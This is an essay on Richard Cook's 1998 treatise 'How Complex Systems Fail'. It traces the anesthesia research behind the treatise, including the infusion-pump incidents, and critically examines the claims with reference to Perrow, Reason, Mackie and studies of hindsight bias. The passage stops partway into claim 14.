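# Richard I. Cook's "How Complex Systems Fail" (1998): origins, form and the eighteen claims

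## The anesthesia and patient-safety research behind the treatise

*How Complex Systems Fail* is a treatise of about four pages that Richard I. Cook, an anesthesiologist and safety researcher at the University of Chicago, wrote in 1998. In eighteen numbered claims, each with a heading and a short paragraph, Cook explains how accidents arise in hazardous work such as medicine, transport and power generation, why people misjudge them afterwards, and how workers keep them rare. He argues in general terms, and the specific cases are in the research he had done over the previous ten years, much of it in operating rooms.

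### From software to the operating room

Cook came to medicine from computing. After graduating from Lawrence University in Wisconsin in 1975, he worked at Control Data Corporation, a computer maker, on finite element analysis (a numerical method used, for example, to calculate how a structure behaves under load). UWM's biographical note *Richard Cook* wryly calls those years "a misspent career in the computer industry". According to Adaptive Capacity Labs' *The Career, Accomplishments, and Impact of Richard I. Cook*, which three colleagues wrote after his death in 2022, he chose medical school in 1980 partly because of the potential for computers to support clinical work someday. He had also designed monitoring systems for operating rooms before he became a doctor.

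Cook received his medical degree from the University of Cincinnati in 1986. In 1987 he joined the anesthesiology department at Ohio State University to study how physicians perform and interact with computers when something goes wrong during an operation. A year later he began working with David Woods, a cognitive systems engineer who had studied nuclear control rooms and cockpits and whose team had just moved to Ohio State. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, founded in 1985, funded them to study what expertise in anesthesia consists of and how it protects patients. Through Woods's laboratory, Cook could compare what he saw in surgery with aviation, air traffic control, space operations and semiconductor manufacturing.

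Cook finished his residency in anesthesiology in 1994, moved to Chicago as an assistant professor, and in 1996 founded the Cognitive technologies Laboratory there. The treatise came out under that laboratory's name.

### The infusion pump that was off

The most fully described piece of this research began with a near miss during a coronary bypass operation. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a book-length report that Cook co-wrote, describes the clinical side. That morning the anesthesia team had set up five infusion controllers, which use microprocessors to regulate how fast a drug drips into a vein. When the patient's systolic blood pressure rose above 160 as the surgeons opened the breastbone, a physician started the controller for sodium nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure fast, at ten drops a minute. The device sounded a no-flow alarm. The team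 checked the tubing, found a closed stopcock, opened it and restarted the device, but the same alarm soon sounded again. By now the pressure was falling anyway, so the operator pressed "off".

The pressure kept falling, to below 60. The team gave fluid, which did not help, and then injected drugs that raise blood pressure, which did. They quickly moved the patient onto the bypass machine. They did not notice that the nitroprusside bag, which had been full before the operation, was empty until they were hanging a bag for another infusion. The patient suffered no lasting harm.

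Reconstructing what had happened in the tubing took some work. The physicians had assembled the controller in a way that let fluid run freely, but a closed stopcock held it back at first. Opening the stopcock released the drug. The controller measured flow by counting drops as they fell through a small chamber. A continuous stream forms no drops, so the "no flow" alarm went off while the drug was pouring in. The sensor hid the chamber from view, and the foil that protected the drug from light hid the bag. The off button cut the power without closing the line.

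The manufacturer and the senior practitioners blamed all this on operator error. In *A Tale of Two Stories*, Cook and Woods (1998) recorded one reaction: "You can't make devices completely idiotproof." Other practitioners were sure that their own skill and vigilance would have saved them.

Exactly a week later the same thing happened to one of the senior practitioners. This time the anesthesiologists realized that the patient's strange blood pressure came from the device, which had a blank screen but was still delivering drug. Cook got a call that "something interesting" was going on, and when he and his partners arrived, the drug was running into a garbage can instead of the patient. They took the device away still in a state that everyone had thought impossible. Over the next 48 hours Cook, drawing partly on his ham radio experience, built an apparatus that showed what the device was doing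 internally. With a video recorder running and the manufacturer's representative in the room, the group then varied the setup and operation of another device of the same kind until it malfunctioned in the same way. Adaptive Capacity Labs dates the event to 1992, but it may have happened somewhat earlier, because the investigation took nearly nine months and Cook, Woods and a colleague published a journal article on the incidents that same year.

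Field observation and laboratory tests followed. One finding shows how a designer can come close to building an "error" into a device. Most of the steps in setting up the controller were apparent from the look of its parts. One was not, and only one page of the 40-page manual mentioned it. Practitioners with dozens of devices to prepare before heart surgery often left it out. Nothing on the controller showed the omission, and checking for it would have meant disconnecting the entire assembly. Practitioners kept forgetting the step even after its omission had contributed to an incident.

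In a brief report to the Food and Drug Administration, the manufacturer said the device had worked as designed in a "custom" setup. Practitioners now disagreed and reported more trouble with it. The researchers investigated two further incidents, and the hospital began using the device less. The group also designed a replacement interface with a visible control that actually stopped the flow. The participants did all this work unpaid.

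Nearly all of this comes from the investigators themselves, and four incidents at one institution are too few to show how often such devices fail. The bench test is stronger evidence. If the group could deliberately put a second unit into the "impossible" state while the manufacturer watched, carelessness in one operating room cannot have been the whole explanation.

### The New Look

"Human error" was a defensible verdict on the first incident, since somebody did misassemble the infusion controller. Cook and Woods objected that the inquiry would normally have ended there. Surveys at the time attributed 70 to 75 percent of anesthetic incidents to the human element, and over 70 percent of aviation incidents to the crew. If people cause three quarters of all trouble, the remedies seem to be stricter rules, the removal of culprits and more automation, though the infusion controller was itself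 a piece of automation.

They call the opposite habit, in which an investigation starts from "human error", the New Look. They did not claim to have invented it. It grew out of a long discussion among engineers, psychologists and social scientists after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, with an early conference in Maine in 1980. Woods and colleagues described it as a road map for posing new questions, not yet a mature body of work. In their oldest example, from 1796, the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant Kinnebrook because the two men's observations did not match. Another astronomer, Bessel, later found that observers differed widely because the method of the day required them to combine the sound of a pendulum clock with the sight of a star against a hairline. Firing Kinnebrook had not solved the problem, which required better instruments and methods.

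The book also connects skill to error. The authors quote the physicist Ernst Mach, who wrote that "knowledge and error flow from the same mental source", and conclude that a researcher who wants to understand failures has to study ordinary, mostly successful work. This is why a grant to study expertise could turn into research on accidents.

They took the terms "sharp end" and "blunt end" from the psychologist James Reason and used them to identify where to look. Practitioners at the sharp end, such as anesthesiologists, nurses, pilots and plant operators, do the hazardous work directly. Managers, regulators, designers and suppliers at the blunt end shape that work from a distance through the money, equipment, rules and incentives they provide. Woods and Cook (1999), in *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure*, a primer for health care, add that the demands from the blunt end sometimes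 conflict. In the pump case, a physician at the sharp end left out a step, and people at the blunt end had designed the step and written the manual.

Woods and colleagues anticipated the objection that this only shifts the blame to managers and designers, and their book opens with a parable about it. An operator enters the wrong number and his machine blows up. Enlightened people explain that the real failures were those of managers and designers, who protest that they had deadlines too and could not have known the consequences. A small voice points out that the enlightened people have the benefit of hindsight, and they do not know what to reply. Later the book offers a reply. Designers and managers are also practitioners, with a sharp end of their own and pressures behind them, so "design error" is no better a place to stop than "operator error". This is consistent, but it leaves open where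 an investigation may reasonably stop and whom an organization should hold to account. In 1999 Woods and Cook were still urging health care to develop new models of accountability, but they did not supply one.

### A case that does not end in acquittal

The pump incidents are a somewhat favorable case for the New Look, because there was a bad device to find. A harder case comes from a collection of anesthesia incidents that Cook, Woods and a colleague had studied in 1991. Cook and Woods used cases of this kind in a 1994 book chapter, "Operating at the Sharp End", and *Behind Human Error* takes much of its analysis from that chapter.

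An elderly patient arrived with a blood clot and was at risk of losing an arm. The patient had diabetes, high blood pressure, an earlier heart attack and signs of worsening heart failure. In the emergency room the patient received insulin and furosemide, a drug that makes the body shed fluid. In the operating room the patient's blood pressure was 210 over 120 and oxygen saturation was 88 percent. The anesthetist raised the oxygen level with a mask and treated the blood pressure with nitroglycerin and then, when it stayed around 200, with nifedipine. Within ten minutes the pressure dropped to 90. The surgeons removed the clot and the patient survived, but later tests showed another heart attack around the time of the emergency room treatment and surgery.

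Colleagues who reviewed the case harshly criticized the anesthetist. They argued that the patient had too little fluid in the circulation and that the anesthetist had acted as if there were too much, although the very high blood sugar, the heavy urine output and the furosemide all suggested too little. One of them described the treatment as "responding from the gut to each little bit of stuff".

Woods and colleagues examined what the anesthetist had to work with, where many investigators would have attributed the case to human error. Heart failure normally comes with too much fluid, but this patient had too little, and the physicians who saw the patient first had missed this too. The low oxygen and the high pressure both needed treating at once, and many of the measures made sense for the immediate problem. The right blood pressure was also hard to determine, because the heart depends on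 pressure for its own blood supply but has to work harder against it. The heart attack might have happened whatever anyone did.

The authors grant that the anesthetist's performance was arguably flawed, but the explanation for it changes the remedy. Telling this anesthetist to be more careful would have been useless, because the trouble was a wrong picture of the patient, not a lack of effort. Practice on cases where the usual associations fail might have helped. So might a different assignment, since the anesthetist did not routinely work in cardiovascular anesthesia, and who looks after which patient is partly decided at the blunt end. The explanation is less certain than in the pump case. The authors could not tell whether the anesthetist held a false belief, oversimplified, or knew the relevant facts and failed to call them to mind, and no bench test could settle the question.

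### Whom Cook was trying to teach

In the mid-1990s, a series of widely reported accidents led people in medicine to take an interest in this research. Betsy Lehman received an overdose of chemotherapy, and a surgeon in Florida amputated Willie King's wrong leg. In October 1996, practitioners, administrators, regulators, lawyers and patients met at the Annenberg Center in California to discuss errors in health care. The meeting led to the National Patient Safety Foundation, which the American Medical Association launched in 1997. Cook sat on the foundation's board and executive committee, and Woods chaired its safety council.

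The foundation's first step toward a research program was a two-day workshop in Chicago in December 1997, where about twenty researchers on human performance and organizations met a similar number of health care leaders. Cook and Woods, with Charlotte Miller of the foundation's staff, turned the transcript into *A Tale of Two Stories*. The first story is the one people tell right after an accident, in which somebody near the patient did something inexplicable. It comes easily because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it. The second story is what researchers find when they study how the work is normally done. In the King case, the first story ended with the surgeon's license revoked. To find a second story, researchers would have started from the symmetry of the human body, which makes wrong-side surgery a standing risk, and asked why the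 hospital's defenses, the checks and procedures meant to prevent such a mistake, had all failed together. No one had done that investigation, so the workshop turned to three areas that researchers had already studied this way, one of which was the infusion controller.

Another was the blood bank. Technicians test a patient's blood for antibodies that would react against a transfusion, and on certain difficult samples practicing technicians got the answer wrong almost half the time. A participant asked why there were not more transfusion reactions. Part of the answer was that a later test, in which the laboratory mixes the chosen blood with the patient's serum, catches many of the mismatches, and some of the rest do no noticeable harm. The report concludes from such cases that an accident needs several contributing factors, "each necessary but only jointly sufficient", and that practitioners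 constantly prevent these factors from combining. The first idea appears in the treatise as claim 3 and the second as claim 17.

Cook mostly wanted to reach people outside safety research. His colleagues remember him working in these years to educate medical leaders, clinicians and the heads of government agencies, and from 1998 to 2000 he advised the head of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs the hospitals for American veterans. He wrote for readers with little time. *A brief look at the New Look in complex system failure* (Cook, 1999) sets out his whole position on a single page with diagrams, and a federal health page, *How Safe Is Our Health Care System?*, reproduced sentences from an earlier version of it. The treatise belongs with these teaching materials, as its subtitle suggests by ending with "the Resulting New Understanding of Patient Safety". The general public paid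 little attention to the subject until 29 November 1999, when, as Hopkins Medicine's *Catch and Correct* (2020) recounts, two evening newscasts led with a leaked Institute of Medicine report on medical errors, *To Err Is Human*, and the news reached more than 100 million people within a week.

Cook seems to have published no account of how he came to write the treatise, so the only accounts come from colleagues. Adaptive Capacity Labs describes it as one of his "non-traditional methods" of teaching, a summary of findings that he first fit onto two pages of card stock so that people could keep it at hand when little could be looked up online.

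## Claims 1 to 8 and 15: how accidents arise and how they are misjudged

The first six claims form one argument about how accidents arise, and each depends on the one before. Claims 7 and 8 describe the mistakes people make when looking back at an accident. Claim 15 comes much later but belongs with them because it gives the practical consequence.

### From hazard to accident

Claim 1 is "Complex systems are intrinsically hazardous systems." Cook's examples are transport, health care and power generation. He argues that people can sometimes change how often they are exposed to the hazard but cannot remove it, because the work itself is hazardous. To make a patient unconscious, for example, an anesthesiologist has to give drugs that can kill. Cook never defines a complex system, so it is hard to say what would count against the claim. His word "irreducibly" is also too strong, because designers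 can sometimes replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, as Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*.

Claim 2, "Complex systems are heavily and successfully defended against failure," follows from this hazard. Because failures have such serious consequences, people add defenses over the years, such as backup equipment, training, procedures and certification. In the infusion pump case, the defenses included the no-flow alarm and the team's monitoring of blood pressure.

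Claim 3 is "Catastrophe requires multiple failures – single point failures are not enough." If the defenses work, they stop a lone fault, so an accident needs several small faults that happen to come together. Cook holds that each is necessary and only the combination is sufficient. The pump incident fits this well, because the mistake in setting up the controller would have done much less harm if the sensor had detected a continuous stream or the off button had closed the line.

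Claim 4 is that complex systems "contain changing mixtures of failures latent within them". People live with a fault that the defenses stop because it looks minor. Removing every such fault would cost too much, and it is hard to see beforehand which ones might contribute to an accident. The mixture keeps changing, partly because of efforts to remove the faults.

It follows that "Complex systems run in degraded mode" (claim 5). A system full of faults is partly broken, but redundancy and people keep it running. The space shuttle is an extreme case. According to Dulac and colleagues, it had over 4,000 components whose failure could lead to the loss of the vehicle, though some had backups. They also report that NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force at any time, which allowed the shuttle to fly with possible problems unresolved.

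Cook adds that reviews after an accident nearly always find earlier near-accidents, and he calls it naive to argue that somebody should have recognized the danger from them. This is too lenient on some organizations, which recognized a problem but carried on anyway. NASA had known for two decades that foam broke off the shuttle's external tank at liftoff, and it kept flying until a piece of foam fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003.

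Claim 6 is "Catastrophe is always just around the corner." If latent failures are always present, they can combine at any time and in nearly any place.

### Perrow and Reason

Little of this was new in 1998. James Reason and the sociologist Charles Perrow had already made much of the argument, but neither is on Cook's reading list, whose seven works are all by him and his collaborators. Cook's group certainly knew the work of both. Woods and Cook quoted Reason in their 1999 primer, and a chapter in the second edition of *Behind Human Error* begins with Perrow's theory.

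Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that failures can affect each other in ways nobody planned for. In a tightly coupled system, there is so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), he counted four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone.

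Unlike Cook, Perrow sorted systems by their complexity and coupling. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so the cause of a failure is easy to see. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher. According to PSNet, a federal website on patient safety, many health care organizations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are tightly coupled. Cook applies claims 3 to 6 to all complex systems, a bolder position than Perrow's, but offers no extra evidence for it.

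Reason (1990) is closer to Cook in wording. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* attributes disasters to many factors, "each one necessary but singly insufficient". Reason separates active failures, the errors of people at the sharp end that do harm at once, from latent failures, which designers, managers and maintenance staff leave behind and which may lie dormant for years. He compares latent failures to pathogens in the body that cause disease only when something else goes wrong. For evidence he used an analysis of 180 reports of significant events that nuclear utilities sent to the industry's own institute in 1983 and 1984. The institute identified 387 root causes, of which operators had initiated only about 8 percent. Most of the rest came from maintenance or management decisions.

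Reason and Cook differ on how well people can assess latent failures before an accident. Reason thought that accidents become more likely as latent failures accumulate, and that people with enough access and knowledge could assess these failures in advance. He also warned that his metaphor would be worthless if people could identify latent failures only after a particular accident. Cook comes close to conceding this in claim 4, where he writes that it is difficult to see before the fact how a flaw might contribute to an accident. If so, a manager who learns that the hospital is full of latent failures still does not know where to look.

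### Claim 3 in numbers

An invented example shows what claim 3 depends on. Suppose that a hospital protects every operation with four defenses, that each defense is faulty in 5 percent of operations, that the faults are independent, and that an accident happens only when all four are faulty at once. In a million operations:

- about 185,000 have at least one faulty defense (1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185);
- about 475 have exactly three;
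- about 6 have all four (0.05⁴ = 0.00000625), and these are the accidents.

The first part of Cook's argument holds up well here. Nearly one operation in five runs in degraded mode, but accidents are very rare. For each accident, a review would find about 76 near-accidents in which the last working defense saved the patient.

If all four defenses depended on the same power supply, and it failed once in 10,000 operations and disabled them all, there would be 100 more accidents, for a total of about 106. About 94 percent of them would involve a power failure. If the hospital halved the fault rate of every defense, the original six accidents would fall to fewer than one, but this would not prevent any of the 100 that involve a power failure.

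Claim 3 is better read as true of systems whose defenses are independent. A defender of the claim could instead count the power failure as four failures, or count the decision to put everything on one supply as an earlier failure. But almost any accident has multiple failures if they are counted that way, so the claim would be nearly trivial. Perrow lists common-mode connections, in which several parts depend on the same thing, among the marks of a complex system, so independence is most doubtful in the systems Cook writes about.

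Cook also says that the failures that combine to cause accidents are small and apparently innocuous. Reason had drawn on Bhopal, *Challenger* and Chernobyl for his account of latent failures. Perrow denied that any of these disasters was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had all made large, avoidable mistakes. He thought system accidents were rare and accidents caused by the failure of a component were "vastly more frequent". Several things did go wrong in each disaster, so Cook's description of the failures as "multiple" fits these cases better than his description of them as "innocuous".

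Dulac and colleagues note that parts can also interact unsafely when none of them has failed. The drop sensor on the infusion controller had arguably not failed, since it correctly counted zero drops.

### Organizations with few accidents

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what it called high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work under time pressure and hardly ever have a disaster. Its subjects were aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electric utility. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) contrasts its study of aircraft carriers with the prevailing conclusion that most organizations doing such work will fail spectacularly at some point, which is roughly claim 6.

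Reason, who was impressed by this work, reports that the same people in these organizations worked under three structures of authority. Authority followed rank in quiet times and skill under heavy load, and in an emergency everyone took up a rehearsed role. When an air traffic controller had too many aircraft on the screen, colleagues would gather around, watch for danger, point it out without saying much, and leave once the load eased.

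Dulac and colleagues, however, argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart. This makes the system loosely coupled, so its record supports Perrow. They add that an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its flights, and that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate anyway. They also object to an early definition by Karlene Roberts, one of the Berkeley researchers, under which an organization is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. It is hard to think of a surviving organization that would not qualify. The later book *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that the units in the original research were parts of larger organizations and did not necessarily represent the whole.

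Claim 6 contains two statements. The first is that the potential for catastrophe never falls to zero. This is hard to dispute, and no safety record could refute it. At six accidents per million operations, a hospital that performs 10,000 a year would wait more than 16 years for one on average, and its managers could easily conclude that they had solved the problem. The second statement is that catastrophe is near, and even Perrow disagrees with Cook about this. After the Bhopal leak, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a disaster like Bhopal, because that also requires the right wind, a crowded neighborhood and people who have had no warning. "Just around the corner" is good advice to a practitioner who is getting complacent, but a poor estimate of how close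 catastrophe is.

### Root causes

Claim 7, "Post-accident attribution to a 'root cause' is fundamentally wrong", applies claim 3 to investigations. If an accident needs several faults and none is enough alone, then no single fault is the cause. Cook concludes that naming one reflects a social need to blame something specific rather than a technical understanding of failure. He cites anthropological fieldwork on how people construct the notion of a cause.

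The philosopher J. L. Mackie analysed the same logic three decades earlier, in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), but reached a different conclusion. He imagines experts who attribute a house fire to a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house on fire, and it was not sufficient, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a sprinkler. But it was an indispensable part of one set of conditions that together were sufficient. Mackie calls this an INUS condition, from the initials of "insufficient", "necessary", "unnecessary" and "sufficient". A is an INUS condition of a result P if "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the other conditions that A needs, and Y for all the other ways P could happen.

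Cook's contributors to an accident look very much like A and X, and Mackie agrees that a result need not have a unique cause. But he does not think the fire experts were wrong. They were explaining why this house caught fire on this occasion and not on others, and the short circuit is the right explanation if the flammable material had been there all along. Mackie calls the range of cases being compared the causal field, and a different field may give a different cause. In the pump case, the way the physicians had assembled the controller explains why the drug ran freely that morning and not on other mornings. The design explains why a device can go on delivering a drug after a physician has switched it off. Both answers are correct, and the manufacturer and the investigators were partly disagreeing about which question to ask.

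Causes that are "each necessary, only jointly sufficient" can still be ranked, even though none is the sole cause. In the invented example, the faults in the four defenses are equally necessary to each of the six accidents. If the hospital can repair one defense in an afternoon but needs a new building to repair the other three, it should repair that one first. A second power supply would prevent most of the other hundred accidents. An investigator who called the shared supply the "root cause" would be using the term loosely, but would still direct money to the right repair.

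The nuclear figures also support root-cause analysis. The analysts found more than two root causes per event and traced few of them to operators, so people can evidently look for root causes without stopping at the first one or at the person closest to the accident.

The "5 Whys" is a weaker method. It comes from Toyota, and the World Health Organization and England's National Health Service have both promoted it for health care. The investigator asks why something happened, then asks why about each answer, about five times in all. John Allspaw, an engineer who brought the treatise to people who run large websites, wrote in a blog post recommending it that even a rudimentary version of the 5 Whys had value. He later changed his mind and inserted a correction: "I did when I first wrote this. Now, I do not."

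Allspaw explained why in *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014). In his example, a server fails because an engineer misused an obscure subsystem. The engineer had not been trained to use it, and the chain of questions ends with a manager who neglects to train new engineers. Each question allows only one answer, and that answer determines the next question, so everything else is left out. The chain also tends to end at a person. Allspaw would instead ask the engineer how they tested the code, what made them confident in it, and how much time pressure they felt.

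This is persuasive against a single chain of questions, though Allspaw admits that the example is a straw man and he does not compare the results of the two methods. He goes too far when he says that investigators construct causes and never find them, since Cook's bench test did find something. Investigators do choose where to stop, and Allspaw quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who says that they sometimes stop at the first event they feel they can correct and sometimes at one that is politically acceptable. Stopping at an event they feel they can correct is a reasonable way to decide what to repair, as long as nobody takes it for a full explanation. Cook was complaining about investigators who stop where it is politically acceptable.

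### Judging people afterwards

Claim 8 is "Hindsight biases post-accident assessments of human performance." Cook argues that once people know how a case ended, the warning signs look more obvious than they were to the practitioners at the time.

The closest test came from his own specialty. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which anesthesia had injured a patient, temporarily or permanently. For each case they wrote a second version, identical except for a plausible outcome of the opposite severity. They divided the cases at random into two sets and gave them to 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study. The anesthesiologists rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. In 15 of the 21 pairs (71 percent), they rated the care significantly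 more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

Strictly speaking, this is outcome bias, judging a decision by its result, whereas hindsight bias concerns how foreseeable the result seems. The two are easy to confuse, and Cook does not separate them. Baron and Hershey (1988) found outcome bias in people who knew they had all the information the decision maker had and who said, when asked, that outcomes should not count. Woods and Cook add that warning people beforehand does not remove the effect.

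Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) measured both biases in a Dutch experiment, reported in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. They gave 191 physicians four emergency cases with a good outcome, a bad outcome or no stated outcome. They had chosen cases in which the care ranged from excellent to poor.

| Case (quality of care) | Rated adequate: good outcome | No outcome | Bad outcome |
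|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma (below average) | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. The physicians also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been, which tests for hindsight bias. For the abdominal pain case, they estimated 15 percent when they did not know the outcome and 32 percent when they knew it was bad.

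The effect is large, but most physicians rated the poor care as inadequate whatever happened to the patient, so Cook goes too far when he calls such analysis simply inaccurate. Good outcomes also bias judgment, which he does not mention in claim 8. A good outcome tripled the share of physicians who were satisfied with poor care, and hospitals seldom investigate cases that end well.

Cook also calls hindsight bias the primary obstacle to accident investigation, but no experiment of this kind could establish that. Perrow puts more weight on interests. If the operators are to blame, the company needs only better operators and can leave the plant as it is. He also describes a chemical plant in West Virginia that federal inspectors declared very safe shortly before an accident. Afterwards they returned, called it an accident waiting to happen and fined the owner. That looks like hindsight bias,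 though the inspectors may also have looked harder the second time.

PSNet recommends hiding the outcome from reviewers. This can work for a stack of patient records, but plane crash investigators already know the outcome. Perrow's suggestion is more useful to them. He points out that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame those conditions, but nobody visits the plants that had both and no accident, and he suggests making that comparison.

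### Remedies that add complexity

Claim 15, "Views of 'cause' limit the effectiveness of defenses against future events", completes the argument. When people attribute an accident to human error, they try to block the action that seemed to cause it. Cook thinks this achieves little, because the latent failures keep changing and the identical accident was already extremely unlikely. The rule or device they add usually makes the system more complex and more tightly coupled, which creates more latent failures and makes them harder to detect.

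Safety measures have contributed to accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and Dulac and colleagues report that part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the disaster.

The invented hospital shows when a remedy of this kind backfires. If faults are independent, the hospital has six accidents per million operations. A fifth defense, also faulty 5 percent of the time, would cut this to 0.3. But if the new device itself causes an accident once in 100,000 operations, it adds ten accidents per million, more than it prevents. Whoever installs the device is unlikely to know how often it will cause accidents.

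Cook's own research contradicts one step of the argument. The infusion controller failed in the same way in the same hospital exactly a week after the first incident. An identical accident is improbable when the conditions that cause it keep changing, but the off button and the drop sensor had not changed. When a flaw is built into equipment that people use every day, a remedy aimed at the last accident may protect the next patient.

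Not every remedy adds complexity, either. Dulac and colleagues agree that redundancy does, and they rank it among the least effective and most costly approaches to safety. Designers can also remove a hazard, loosen the coupling between parts, or shape two connectors so that nobody can join the wrong pair. Reason thought it futile to try to prevent particular unsafe acts one by one, since people will always find new ones, and wanted organizations to correct the conditions that produce them, such as bad training or impossible schedules. Claim 15 holds best for extra alarms, checks and rules, which are also the remedies an organization can introduce fastest after an accident.

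## Claims 9 to 14 and 16 to 18: how people at work create safety

The remaining nine claims are mostly about days when nothing goes badly wrong. Cook thinks accidents stay rare largely because practitioners keep preventing them, usually while doing other work.

### One weekend in the operating rooms

In *Operating at the Sharp End*, Cook and Woods (1994) describe a weekend at a large hospital when four anesthesiologists, three of them still in training, faced five emergency operations. One patient had a perforated internal organ, another needed an artery in the leg rebuilt, and one of the five cases was in a different building. The main building had enough nurses and technicians to run two operating rooms at once. Surgeons complained about the wait, and a nurse insisted that her case go first. The hospital was also a trauma center, so the team had to be able to start a major operation at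 less than ten minutes' notice.

The anesthesiologist in charge assigned everyone, including herself. For about an hour, nobody was free for a trauma patient or a cardiac arrest elsewhere in the hospital. No trauma patient came, and the team finished all five operations. Many of the staff thought it was a typical weekend.

Claim 9 is "Human operators have dual roles: as producers & as defenders against failure." Cook adds that outsiders see only the first role in quiet times and only the second after an accident. On this weekend the two roles were hard to separate. A perforated organ becomes more dangerous the longer it goes untreated, so starting that operation served both roles. The conflict was between patients already in the hospital and one who might arrive.

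Claim 10, "All practitioner actions are gambles", covers decisions like that of the anesthesiologist, who did not know how long the operations would take or whether a trauma patient was coming. Cook points out that people usually recognize a gamble only when it fails. But if every action is a gamble, the word does not distinguish sensible decisions from reckless ones, which requires knowing the odds.

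Here they can be estimated roughly. Patients who needed immediate trauma surgery came in once or twice a week. If they arrived evenly, the chance of one in any given hour was 0.6 to 1.2 percent. It was probably lower that day, because it was still fairly early and most trauma came in the late evening or early morning. Holding an anesthesiologist back would have pushed the waiting operations toward those hours. Not holding one back looks like a good bet for one day, but a hospital that made the same bet every weekend would have a 27 to 46 percent chance of losing it at least once a year.

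Claim 11, "Actions at the sharp end resolve all ambiguity", explains why the decision fell to her. The general rule was to keep an anesthesiologist available for trauma, but the surgeons expected their emergencies to start promptly, and nobody had told her which mattered more. When she assigned the last person, she settled the question for the hospital. If a trauma patient had then arrived, a reviewer could have cited the rule against her.

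Administrators often reply that patient safety should outweigh everything else. Cook and Woods call this naive, because "the safest anesthetic is the one that is not conducted." Putting safety first would not have helped her much, since each option was safer for somebody.

Stricter rules do not necessarily remove the ambiguity. After the Three Mile Island accident, managers at one nuclear plant required workers to follow written procedures exactly. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other, so a worker could be at fault for breaking one or for following it. The workers quietly went back to what one of them called "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". Cook's "all" is still too strong, because the hospital had settled part of the question in advance by staffing only two rooms.

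### Adapting, and learning to adapt

Claim 12 is "Human practitioners are the adaptable element of complex systems." Cook lists four kinds of adaptation, and his research with Woods and others includes a case that fits each:

- **Reducing the exposure of vulnerable parts.** Anesthesiologists who had to use a new monitoring computer set up its screen in advance, so that nobody would need to search through menus at a critical moment.
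- **Concentrating resources where demand is likely.** One reason for assigning everyone early that weekend was to have people free again by late evening.
- **Keeping a way to retreat or recover.** Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, mention a team that had already anesthetized a patient when the intensive-care bed it was counting on fell through. The team called off the operation.
- **Detecting trouble early enough to cut back.** A hospital that had run out of beds created a nursing post to keep track of them, and senior managers took part in deciding which operations could start.

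Some adaptations help one unit but harm the rest. Cook and Rasmussen report that when beds were short, practitioners sometimes kept patients in intensive care after they were ready to leave, to save the beds for their own surgical patients. Others claimed that an empty bed was being cleaned. Both tricks worked locally but prolonged the shortage.

People can adapt only as far as their skill allows. Claim 13 is "Human expertise in complex systems is constantly changing." Technology changes what practitioners need to know, and experts leave. A hospital therefore needs its experts for the hardest cases but also has to train their successors. That weekend the anesthesiologist in charge had to decide whom to send to the other building, where help was far away. The arterial reconstruction needed her most experienced colleague because such patients usually have heart disease, but it would occupy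 that person for a long time. If the senior person always takes such cases, the residents never learn to do them.

The conflict is worst when everyone is busy. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, describes research by the physician Natalie Held on intensive-care rounds, where overload can impair both patient care and the teaching of trainees. Cook does not say how a hospital should divide its experts' time, but the answer probably depends on how soon it expects to lose them.

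### A new monitor for heart surgery

In claim 14, "Change introduces new forms of failure", Cook argues that an organization with few accidents often adopts new equipment to get rid of small, frequent failures, but may get large, rare ones instead. Woods and colleagues give the alarm clock as an example. People who set a clock with hands may be a few minutes off. With a digital clock, they can set the exact minute but be twelve hours off if they confuse a.m. and p.m.

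A bad trade of this kind can look good for years. Suppose a new device prevents 50 short delays a year at a hospital but causes one death in every 100,000 operations. At 10,000 operations a year, the hospital has a 74 percent chance of seeing no such death in the first three years, during which it will avoid 150 delays. It will probably have changed other equipment too by the time a patient does die, so the cause will be hard to trace.

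In *Adapting to new technology in the operating room* (1996), Cook and Woods studied one such change as it happened. A hospital had introduced a computerized system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. They traced how physicians worked with it during 22 heart and chest operations, most of them with a heart-lung machine.

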